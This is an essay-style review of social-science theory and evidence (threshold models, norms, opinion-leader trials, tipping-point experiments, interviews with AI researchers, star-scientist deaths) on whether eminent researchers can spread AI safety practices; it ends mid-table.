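The average opinion in a group is a poor guide to how far a behavior will spread. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have. He tried bell-shaped distributions of these thresholds with an average of 25. If most people's thresholds are close to the average, at most about six people end up rioting. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, passes about 12.2, the number of rioters jumps from six to nearly 100. So almost everyone in one field could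 use a safety practice that almost no one uses in another, even if the average opinion of it is the same in both.

### What a respected researcher could change

Suppose the people in the stalled crowd are researchers and the practice is safety testing. One researcher tests, and two others will start once two people are testing. If a respected professor persuades either of those two to follow a single colleague, all 100 end up testing. Persuading someone with a threshold of 50 to start at once would have the same result, because two people would then be testing. But lowering the most reluctant researcher's threshold from 99 to 60 would change nothing, because the number testing would never reach 60.

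Now suppose that five researchers test regardless of what others do, and the other 95 all have thresholds of 30 or more. If the professor persuades ten of the 95 to lower their thresholds to ten, nothing happens, because only five people are testing. If she gets those ten thresholds down to five, the ten join, but the practice stops spreading at 15 people. She has to bring in 25 people before it can spread without her. On this model, an eminent researcher can make a large difference in a field that is nearly ready to change, but very little in one with a wide gap between the enthusiasts and everyone else. Machine learning in 2013 looked more like the second kind, with a handful of people worried about Friendly AI and many others who had never heard of the problem.

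The professor may count for more than one person, though. Granovetter imagined someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 out of 100 have joined. This person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. To this person, 63 out of 120 seem to have joined, or 52.5%, so this person joins too. The arithmetic would be the same for famous colleagues instead of friends.

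But friends who don't riot also count double. In Granovetter's simulations, friendship rarely raised the number of rioters in the stalled crowd above five or ten. In most versions of the crowd where everyone was expected to riot, the most common result was a single rioter. Fame could work against a safety practice in the same way. If a fifth of the field has adopted the practice but only a tenth of the famous researchers have, people who watch the famous researchers will think it is rarer than it is.

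Luck also affects whether a norm spreads. Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a large city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the crowds have nobody willing to start, and another 14% have one person willing to start but nobody willing to follow just one. So just over half never get past one person, although all the crowds come from the same population. Machine-learning researchers work in partly separate groups, so a practice could take over one subfield and fail in another by chance, and we would learn little from a single success about why it happened.

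Outcomes in real communities probably depend less than this on who happens to be in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in people's behaviour reduces this dependence. A likely reason is that someone who tries the practice on a whim can fill a gap that would have stopped it from spreading.

Granovetter noted that his model is of little interest where nearly all thresholds are 0% or 100%, since other people's behaviour then makes no difference. He borrowed Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, mostly in response to the rain and not to one another. A sudden advance in AI could similarly make researchers all become more cautious in the same month without following anybody.

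Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. We can infer them afterwards from the order in which people adopted something, but any order fits some set of thresholds, so this explains nothing by itself. Granovetter described a better test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier related thresholds to the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Even the good results need some caution, because some of the characteristics dated from after the adoption period began. A similar study of a safety practice would need the date when each laboratory adopted it, which companies often don't publish.

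### Expectations and private opinion

A threshold describes what someone will do, not whether they think it is right. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't approve of breaking the law or particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would lose status if they admitted their reluctance.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account of norms on beliefs of this kind in "The Rules We Live By" (2006). She defines a social norm as existing when enough members of a group know that a rule applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe two things: that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). These beliefs are sufficient for some people, while others comply only if they also think they might be punished or rewarded.

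People differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will, so they still have something like Granovetter's thresholds. A norm can also exist when nobody follows it. If most machine-learning researchers would test their systems provided that their colleagues did so and expected it of them, testing is already a norm in Bicchieri's sense. They don't follow it because they don't believe that both conditions hold.

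Researchers can privately agree with the arguments for safety and carry on as before. In the book chapter *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri reports that general attitudes correlate weakly, if at all, with behaviour, and that people's beliefs about what others approve of matter more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion from research in social psychology. In one of Bicchieri's examples, from Oregon in the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference could easily make the same mistake about how much other reviewers value safety tests.

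A famous researcher who says in public that AI worries her can help change the field's norms without changing anyone's mind, because colleagues who already agreed with her learn that it is respectable to say so. But if she then releases her next system without testing it, her colleagues will conclude that testing is optional. On Bicchieri's account, testing will become a norm only if they see her do the tests and believe that she would think less of them for not testing.

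Attitudes predict behaviour better when they are about that specific behaviour. We would therefore learn more by asking a researcher whether she would delay her next paper to look for a particular fault than by asking whether she thinks AI is dangerous.

Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild*, objects that expectations play only a minor part in everyday compliance. For example, a no-smoking sign is enough to keep people in a waiting room from smoking, and they start wondering what everyone else thinks only when somebody lights a cigarette. Guala accepts that expectations matter when people enforce a norm or try to change it, so his objection does little to weaken Bicchieri's account of how a new practice starts. But it does suggest that the practice could later survive with much less effort, perhaps as standard evaluation software that everyone runs without thinking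 about it.

A researcher's position in a network may also matter more than their eminence. *Norm Change* (Bicchieri and Funcke, 2018) simulated the effect of "trendsetters", the first people to abandon a norm, and found that the network around them can help or hinder the change. A professor with a huge public following but few collaborators might therefore have less effect on how researchers work than a less famous one whose former students run a dozen laboratories. The paper studies how people drop an old norm, whereas safety advocates mainly want to add a new one. They may have to do both if the new practice can't become established while researchers admire whoever publishes first.

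### Science as a social movement

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is about scholars who organise to change their own field. Such a movement has a fairly coherent programme and recommends practices that its members' colleagues find contentious. Frickel and Gross considered such movements inherently political, because a movement that succeeds will redirect attention, power and other scarce resources from some people to others.

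MIRI took an interest in this theory. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel nine months after the 2013 meeting and listed the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs, equipment and prestige, and if it has more places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. Its success also depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns people in the field already have.

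Frickel and Gross mention high-status dissenters only in their proposition about how movements begin. Such dissenters can help later, since prestige is one of the resources, but a movement with famous supporters and no jobs for its students should still struggle. The early history of Friendly AI doesn't quite fit the proposition about beginnings, because its founders had low status among AI researchers. Frickel and Gross could reply that they were talking about likelihoods, or that the movement inside machine learning began only when insiders such as Stuart Russell took up the subject.

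The other propositions match some of the advice MIRI received. Jacob Steinhardt suggested starting from researchers' existing worries, which is a matter of framing. Holden Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers, and a laboratory where people work together for years should be a better place to recruit than a week-long workshop.

If respect alone is supposed to spread a practice, donations are a rival explanation for its spread. Frickel and Gross instead treat funding as part of how any movement succeeds. In practice, funding is hard to separate from eminence, because famous professors attract grants and grants pay for students. If safety research grew after gaining both famous supporters and large donations, Frickel and Gross's theory would fit well, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone had followed the famous supporters' example.

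Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary in science, but the ones that win have champions who build networks and alliances. He thought people were largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In the United States, he said, people who denied climate change organised first and blocked policy despite good data on the other side, and scientists then organised better in response. He thought this back-and-forth between movements and their opponents was common in science. AI safety advocates who begin to win over machine learning researchers should therefore expect some colleagues to organise against them.

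Frickel and Gross offered the four propositions as a starting point, drawing on case studies of movements that succeeded and failed. Frickel said that case studies alone can't produce general knowledge, and he wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries. The theory is also easy to confirm in hindsight, because most movements that have any success will have had some money, some allies and a message that appealed to somebody.

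### The resistance of established scientists

The physicist Max Planck was much less hopeful about persuading eminent people. He wrote in his scientific autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it convinces those opponents. This claim, now known as Planck's principle, implies that safety advocates who court the leaders of machine learning are trying to persuade the people least likely to change their minds.

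Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, quoted Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and gave a reason for the resistance. Scientists learn their subject through a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model achievements, and their confidence that it will solve the remaining problems makes them productive. Those who have built long careers on that confidence are slow to give it up. Kuhn observed that the people who invent new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to the field. He didn't think it was unscientific to resist a new paradigm, and he expected most scientists to accept it eventually, but he thought the older and more experienced ones were the most likely to hold out.

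Economists have since tested Planck's principle on the careers of eminent scientists. Even if it holds for new theories, it may not apply to every safety practice. A professor who has spent thirty years on neural networks can add a test for dangerous behaviour without admitting that she was wrong. She would have to give up far more if Eliezer Yudkowsky was right that safety requires a different kind of AI from the start. Kuhn's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's version of Friendly AI than for a test that developers can add to a finished system.

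Machine learning has also grown quickly, so advocates may not have to wait for established researchers to die. In a field that doubles in size every five years, newcomers make up at least three-quarters of researchers after ten years. However, many newcomers will have learned from established professors, who can pass on their priorities along with their methods.

### When caution is costly

All of this assumes that a researcher who accepts a practice can afford to use it. Suppose two competing laboratories are each deciding whether to spend two months on safety tests. Both would prefer that everyone tested, but each gains an advantage by skipping the tests while the other does them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Bicchieri uses in *The Rules We Live By*, the first laboratory's results look like this:

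| | Second laboratory tests | Second laboratory skips |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory tests | 3 | 0 |
| First laboratory skips | 4 | 1 |

The first laboratory gains a point by skipping the tests, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both skip the tests and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by running them. This can happen even if both believe the tests are worthwhile.

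Bicchieri argues that a norm changes what the players want. Someone who follows the norm likes it best when both laboratories test, followed by both skipping, only the rival testing, and being the only one to test. This creates two stable outcomes, both testing and both skipping, because each laboratory will do what it expects the other to do. If the other laboratory seems likely to break the norm, people go back to acting selfishly. A respected researcher can help by making her colleagues confident that others will comply. Merely setting an example isn't enough, because a rival that cares only about its own results will let her spend the two months on testing and skip it themselves.

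The argument is weaker if the practice takes little effort. In *Norms and norm change*, Alger and Bayer (2024) connect the dilemma to Granovetter's model by deriving each person's threshold from their preferences and their beliefs about the material benefits. If a researcher comes to think that testing takes two days rather than two months, her threshold should fall. An eminent researcher might therefore do more good by releasing free testing software than by publicly testing her own systems, since the software lowers thresholds throughout the field, including those of people who have no particular respect for her.

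The payoffs also assume that everyone does better when both laboratories test, which may be wrong. If an accident would mainly harm the public, the laboratories could do well when both skip testing, and they would then have little reason of their own to want the norm. The sociologist James Coleman argued that norms arise where an activity harms other people and that they correct it through sanctions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a useful norm doesn't appear just because people need it, and societies have put up with corruption even when it brought them close to collapse. The encyclopedia also describes a hypothesis that cooperative norms develop in close-knit groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly. If that is right, a norm is more likely to develop among a few frontier developers whose staff know each other than among the thousands of authors who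 submit to a large conference, although the developers also have the most money at stake.

### Predictions for machine learning

Each of these accounts makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Some could hold for one safety practice but not another.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Researchers adopt a practice after enough of the colleagues they watch have done so, and a small push sometimes has a large effect | Researchers adopt it at the same moment after an outside event, or without regard to how many others have |
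| Expectations | Conduct changes when researchers see colleagues using a practice and believe that those colleagues expect it of them | Researchers change their conduct as soon as they privately accept the argument, whatever they think others do or expect |
| Intellectual movements | Safety research grows where it has prestige, money, contact with recruits and a message that suits the field | It grows equally well in places that lack these things |
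| Planck and Kuhn | Young researchers and newcomers change first, and established leaders hold out | Established leaders change early, and younger researchers change after them |
| Collective action | Practices that slow a competitor down stay rare unless somebody enforces them | Competing companies keep up a costly practice for years without pressure from laws or customers |

A practice that is easy to adopt and improves the product could spread under any of these models, so a better test is a practice that makes systems safer but slows down the people who use it. Laboratory experiments can show whether a committed minority can change a group's norms at all, but the volunteers' careers are rarely at stake.

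## Experiments on respected messengers and committed minorities

The most realistic experiments on respected messengers come from medicine, where participants are doing their real jobs. Doctors often keep to an old practice for years after research shows that another works better. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 30% to 40% of patients don't get the treatment the evidence supports. It reviews trials of one remedy, which is to ask doctors and nurses already trusted by their colleagues to promote the better practice.

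### Trusted colleagues in medicine

In a typical trial, researchers ask the staff of several hospitals which colleagues they learn from. In some of the hospitals, chosen at random, they have those colleagues, called opinion leaders, promote a guideline. Months later, they compare how often staff follow it in these hospitals and in the others. The guidelines covered practices such as prescribing statins for heart disease, looking after urinary catheters and making fewer surgical cuts during childbirth.

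Flodgren and colleagues found 24 randomised trials, 18 of which gave results they could compare. In the median trial, compliance with the guideline rose by 10.8 percentage points more with opinion leaders than without them. So if both sets of hospitals started at 50% and those without opinion leaders rose to 55%, those with them would reach about 66%. In the middle half of the trials, the difference was between 3.5 and 14.6 points. Nine of the 24 trials had a high risk of bias and four a moderate risk, but leaving these out did not change the median.

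Some attempts went badly. An earlier edition of the review covered 18 trials with a median gain of 12 points, but *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports that results ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72.

In 19 of the 24 trials, the researchers combined opinion leaders with other measures, such as reminders on patients' charts, lectures or feedback on each doctor's record. Two sets of trials isolate the effect of opinion leaders. In the five that compared opinion leaders alone with doing nothing, the median gain was 9.15 points. In those where both groups received the same other measures and only one had opinion leaders, it was 7.1 points. In both sets, the middle half of the results started slightly below zero, so a fair number of these trials found little or no benefit.

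In 14 trials the researchers chose these people by giving staff a questionnaire about which colleagues were knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching. In eight more they asked a few well-informed people, and in the other two they combined methods. Flodgren and colleagues would also have included trials that used celebrities, or people picked for their senior posts, but found none. The results therefore apply to colleagues whom others at work ask for advice, and who aren't necessarily eminent. A famous AI professor may have that role among her own students and co-authors, but most of the field knows her only from her papers and talks.

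Flodgren and colleagues also describe opinion leaders as people who earn their influence partly by conforming to their group's norms, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to change those norms. A doctor who promotes a guideline is asking colleagues to do what their profession already recommends. In 2013 machine learning had no agreed guideline on advanced AI, so a respected researcher would have had to persuade her colleagues that they needed one.

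It is also hard to tell what the opinion leaders did. Sixteen of the trials didn't report how often they dealt with their colleagues. *Changing hearts and minds* (2024) points out that many of them taught formal classes or sent out teaching materials, although the theory behind the trials is about informal influence. *‘It depends’* (2024), an overview of 86 reviews of ways to get research into clinical practice, calls the usefulness of Flodgren and colleagues' review questionable because it can't show what makes an opinion leader effective. That is a reasonable complaint from someone planning a campaign. The trials are still evidence that opinion leaders have some effect, but they leave open whether colleagues copied their example or just learned from their teaching.

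More compliance may not improve results either. In a trial in Argentina and Uruguay, 45% fewer women bled heavily after giving birth, but a trial with colon cancer surgeons barely changed how often the cancer came back locally. Flodgren and colleagues rated the evidence on patients' health as very uncertain. Similarly, a respected researcher could get her colleagues to run many more safety tests without making their systems any safer.

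### Influential students in 56 schools

All the medical trials set out to find influential people, so they can't show whether ordinary colleagues would have done just as well. *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow, reports a school experiment that can test this. The researchers mapped the social networks of 56 New Jersey middle schools, with 24,191 students in all. According to the description of the study's data, they then randomly selected some of the schools, drew a random group of 20 to 32 students in each, and encouraged those students to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict.

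The students decided which kinds of conflict to tackle. They made up slogans with hashtags and turned them into posters, according to *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which describes a later version of the programme.

Paluck and her colleagues drew the groups at random, so some contained more "social referents", students who attract an unusual amount of attention from the others. Some of these students were heavily involved in their school's conflicts. The programme had a stronger effect in schools where the group contained more referents, and the referents spread the impression that conflict was less normal at their school. Because chance determined which schools got more referents, this is good evidence that the choice of messenger matters. It also fits Bicchieri's account of how expectations change behaviour.

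The overall effect is less certain. The 2016 paper reported that the programme reduced schools' records of student conflict by 30%, but Paluck and her colleagues lowered this to 25% in a *Correction* (2018). They had calculated the 30% by dividing a rounded estimate of the fall, 0.06, by a rounded average for the comparison schools, 0.20, and only one of these figures allowed for differences between the students. They also noted that the overall effect wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which means that a difference that large would turn up more than one time in 20 even if the programme did nothing.

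The finding about social referents therefore comes from a programme that may not have worked very well on average, so it would be good to see it repeated. The Indonesian version can't test the finding, because its staff deliberately choose well-connected students. Even if conflict fell, we wouldn't know whether less popular students could have achieved the same.

Schools are also an easier setting for changing norms than machine learning in one respect. The authorities already opposed bullying, and New Jersey had recently passed a law requiring anti-bullying training for teachers, so a student who put up a poster had the staff's support. An AI researcher who criticises how her colleagues work may be criticising the people who decide whether to hire her.

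### Committed minorities and the 25% tipping point

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the theory that a minority with no more power or money than anyone else can overturn a convention if it is large enough and never gives way.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each pair of players saw the same photograph of a face, and both typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Then everyone changed partners. Players saw only what they and their partners had typed, and they didn't know how many people were playing. Every group soon settled on one name.

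The experimenters then added confederates who kept using a different name whatever their partners did. They ran five trials, each with one group that was less than 25% confederates and another that was 25% or more.

| Confederates' share of the group | What the other players did |
|---|---|
| Less than 25% (five groups) | On average 6% were using the new name at the end |
| 25% to 27% | Between 72% and 100% took up the new name |
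| 31% | All of them took it up |

The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a sudden change like this from a simple model. Each player remembers about 12 recent rounds and picks the name that would have earned the most in them. If confederates make up 15% of the group and everyone else still uses the old name, a player has about a 0.07% chance of seeing the new name in at least seven of 12 rounds, so hardly anybody switches. If confederates make up 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times as high. That is still small, but the game has many rounds, and each player who switches makes the new name more common.

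In simulations of very large groups, the tipping point was a committed minority of about 24.3%. Giving players longer memories raised it, though it stayed well below half, and biasing them towards the old name raised it only slightly. Centola and colleagues stressed that 25% isn't a universal figure, but their results count against some earlier models, in which a committed 10% was enough to tip the group.

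If 10,000 researchers were active in machine learning, a quarter of them, or 2,500, would have to insist on safety tests. But players in the experiment could meet anyone in their group, while researchers deal mostly with people in their own speciality. In a laboratory of 40, ten determined people might be enough, at least if the director left the decision to the staff.

A respected researcher could help to gather such a minority, but the people they persuade may not be committed. If 15% of a field already tests its systems, and trusted colleagues raise this by 10.8 points, as in the median medical trial, the total is just over 25%. This won't be enough if the newcomers stop testing as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In the groups where the minority was too small, a few players switched to the new name, but all of them eventually went back to the old one.

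### When the old practice pays better

In the naming game, neither name is better than the other, so someone who switches loses money only until most other people switch too, and then earns as much as before. A laboratory that runs two months of safety tests, however, spends those two months no matter how many other laboratories run them.

The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section shows how much this matters. In it, a laboratory gets 3 points if both test, 4 if only it skips, 1 if both skip and 0 if only it tests. If p is the share of rivals that test, a laboratory that tests gets 3p points on average, while one that skips gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Skipping is therefore one point better whatever p is. Neither a committed minority of 25% nor a committed majority of 75% would make testing the better choice for the remaining laboratories.

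A tipping point appears only if the laboratories that test also penalise those that don't, for example by rejecting papers that lack tests or refusing to collaborate with the people who wrote them. Suppose that a laboratory that skips the tests loses s points whenever it deals with a rival that penalises it. If a share p of laboratories test and all of them penalise, skipping is now worth 1 + 3p − sp on average, and testing is better when sp is more than 1. The tipping point is 25% when s is 4 and 50% when s is 2. There is none when s is 1 or less.

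Eminent researchers can also influence the field through penalties, which work more like enforced rules than like the admiration the theory relies on. A professor who reviews papers and writes references can impose a larger penalty than a student can, so a small group of powerful people might be enough to change the field's norms. But these penalties have little effect on a company that doesn't publish and has plenty of applicants.

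Centola and colleagues paid their players only for matching, and the bias towards the old name in their simulations is more like habit than a real advantage. Their result is therefore best applied to safety practices that become convenient once they are common, such as a shared format for reporting a model's known faults. It is a poor guide to promises to delay a profitable product.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

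None of these experiments involved AI researchers, but Vael Gates, who wasn't one, interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and the other five on recommendation. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the interviews, Gates reports sending the interviewees unsolicited emails and paying them for their time.

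Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 95 people who gave an opinion on the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid. Of the 91 who gave an opinion on the second, 55 said the same of that one. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the argument invalid during the same conversation.

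At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees with some yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied:

| Question | Yes | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 | 51% |
| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 | 15% |

The 95% reply rate is excellent, and it surprised Gates in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. But all 86 researchers had already agreed to spend up to an hour talking about the future of AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than those who would have declined an interview. They were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, and some may have replied out of politeness.

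About 45% of those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Such an effect doesn't have to be agreement. Some of the others may have come to accept the argument later, and some may only have become clearer about why they rejected it.

The study had no comparison group, so we also can't tell how many researchers would have changed their views without an interview. Impressive systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2, came out between the interviews and the follow-up and may have changed some views. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the follow-up, so it can't explain the changes. Gates could have estimated the interviews' effect by sending the same questions about beliefs to similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed, then comparing the changes in the two groups.

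The 12 people who reported new actions are the most interesting, because the theory has to change what people do. A yes could mean anything from starting a new project to reading another paper. People who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were about twice as likely to say yes as those who had not (19% compared with 9%), but those percentages represent nine people and three people.

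None of the 12 had said in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment. Of the 13 people who had, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. Among those who had said no to alignment research, about a quarter later reported some new action. These numbers are too small to prove much, and Gates didn't ask everyone the question, but they fit Bicchieri's finding that general attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. They are also a reason to be careful with surveys in which researchers express support for safety work.

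Gates asked researchers what would get them to work on alignment, and they wanted to know about specific projects close to their existing interests and skills. Jacob Steinhardt had given MIRI much the same advice in January 2014. Gates concluded that people recruiting researchers should offer them concrete problems they can add to their current work, rather than general philosophical ideas.

The interviews also hint that prominent researchers may be easier to persuade, which is the opposite of what Planck would lead us to expect. Those who accepted both arguments had a higher h-index on average (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each). They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among the 67 people for whom Gates had both pieces of information.

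This is only a hint, though. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews, tested many correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so some will look strong by chance. Few interviewees were eminent. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and the median h-index was 8. The five people Gates chose on recommendation were generally more senior, but Gates picked them because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful to hear, which could have exaggerated the pattern.

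Gates's results count slightly against the theory because Gates wasn't a famous AI researcher. If half of those who replied really changed their beliefs after talking with an outsider, then an hour of patient discussion may have much of the effect people expect from a respected messenger. A famous researcher might have done better, but she wouldn't have time to spend an hour with everyone in the field.

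### Which texts researchers liked

Gates also ran a small pilot study with Collin Burns to find out which introductions to AI safety appealed to researchers. They picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and paid them to go through eight sets of articles and talks. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The rough order was as follows, with equals signs for ties and no position given for agreement with Paul Christiano's talk.

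| Writer or speaker | Background | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | Interviewer of AI researchers | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | Language-model researcher | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell | AI professor and textbook author | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 6= | – | 4= |
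| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a charitable foundation | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers. In their comments, participants asked for more evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular with effective altruists, so advocates who recommend what convinced them may be choosing pieces that appeal less to researchers.

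The ratings seem to support the idea that respected messengers are more persuasive, but the pieces also differed in style and content. Steinhardt's posts mostly argued that AI systems can change in surprising ways as they grow, and hardly mentioned alignment. Carlsmith argued directly that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. Readers may have preferred Steinhardt because he was a colleague, because he wrote in their style or because he asked them to believe less. Everyone also went through the material in a set order, so an earlier piece could have affected their view of a later one.

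Eminence alone does not explain the ranking well. Russell was the best-known AI researcher on the list, yet participants preferred Gates's talk to his article. The article was eight years old by 2022, which may have counted against it. Gates's talk may have had an unfair advantage because participants knew that Gates was running the study. Gates thought this had made little difference and noted that participants were happy to criticise.

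With only 28 raters, small differences between average ratings could be due to chance. If individual ratings typically fall about 1.5 points from the average, the average could easily be off by half a point in either direction. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether anyone changed their mind, so a researcher could have given Steinhardt a 7 without changing their views or their work.

One reader of the results suggested isolating the effect of status by showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names switched. Gates agreed that status seemed important, but doubted that they would have the time, money and access to researchers to try it.

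To test the theory itself, the experimenters would also have to measure what people did afterwards. They could send the same proposal for a safety test to many conference authors, with a famous researcher's endorsement on half of the copies and an unknown researcher's on the rest. A year later they would check each group's papers for the test. If 10% of authors used it without the famous name and 20.8% with it, the same gain as in the median medical trial, they would need about 170 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To keep colleagues in different groups from influencing one another, they could assign whole laboratories instead of individuals, as many of the medical trials did with hospitals, but they would then need considerably more authors.

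## Statistical studies of eminent scientists

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares fields in the life sciences whose famous scientists died in mid-career with similar fields whose leaders lived. Economists can't randomly assign famous scientists to research fields, but they can use these deaths as a substitute if the timing has nothing to do with how the fields are doing.

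### What happens when a star dies

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for achievements such as large grants, heavily cited papers, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. On average, they died at 61 and had published 138 papers.

A field as broad as genetics is too big to show one person's effect, so Azoulay and colleagues studied much smaller ones. For each paper the star published as senior author in her last five years, an algorithm found other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It did not use the articles' authors or reference lists. Each set of articles counted as a subfield, and the average subfield had about 76 articles when the star died.

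This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 more around papers by living stars, which they matched to papers by the stars who had died by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. If output later fell by 10% in the comparison subfields but by only 4% in those that had lost a star, they would attribute the difference of about six points to the death. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the main results held whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness.

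Azoulay and colleagues left out the star's own papers and divided the rest into two groups. After the star died, papers by people who had ever written with the star fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators usually wrote about 11% of a subfield's papers, so a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers would produce about nine by collaborators and 97 by others. The overall rise of about 5% could be due to chance, but the shift from collaborators to others is much clearer, and it grew over the following years.

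Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but they drew on newer research and mostly cited work from outside the subfield. The number of papers by scientists who hadn't collaborated with the star that ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. These scientists didn't publish more in total, so they were probably writing fewer papers on other subjects.

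### How stars keep others out

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign of one obvious explanation, that stars reject their rivals' papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals.

They then divided the subfields in half in several ways and compared how much the non-collaborators' output grew after the death:

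| What they divided the subfields by | Growth in the lower half | Growth in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| The star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| The star's research funding | 1% | 18% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators, a sign that they edited journals | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's funding | 19% | 9% |

The first two rows suggest that outsiders stay away because they don't want to challenge someone so accomplished. The other two, which cover only the more eminent stars, suggest that collaborators can keep outsiders away even after the star dies. Growth was also weaker where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly wrote papers with one another. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because some of these differences could easily be due to chance and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

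If machine learning works similarly, a professor who thinks AI safety is a waste of time could keep safety-minded newcomers out of her speciality without rejecting any of their papers. Changing her mind might matter a lot, even if none of her existing colleagues changed theirs, because newcomers would no longer expect opposition.

However, Azoulay and colleagues measured what happens when a star dies, not when she changes her mind. Her collaborators may publish less because they have lost her ideas and help rather than her example. Scientists also already want to publish papers, so we can't infer from a change in the number of papers whether colleagues would spend two months on safety tests because a star did.

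### Where an idea starts

A researcher's university can also affect how widely her ideas spread. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), Morgan, Economou and colleagues studied this in computer science, the closest field to machine learning in these studies. They used the career histories of 5,032 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in the subject. They measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates as professors elsewhere. Eighteen departments had trained half of the professors, and only 12% of professors worked somewhere more prestigious than where they took their doctorates.

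Morgan and colleagues first checked whether professors carry ideas with them when they move. They searched the titles of 200,476 publications for five topics and found 241 cases in which a department took up a topic for the first time. In 88 of these, or 37%, a newly hired professor had brought the topic. In the others, somebody already in the department started working on it.

Some new hires would appear to bring a topic by coincidence. To allow for this, Morgan and colleagues randomly shuffled the titles among the papers, kept the publication dates fixed, and counted again.

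| Topic | Share of adoptions through hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
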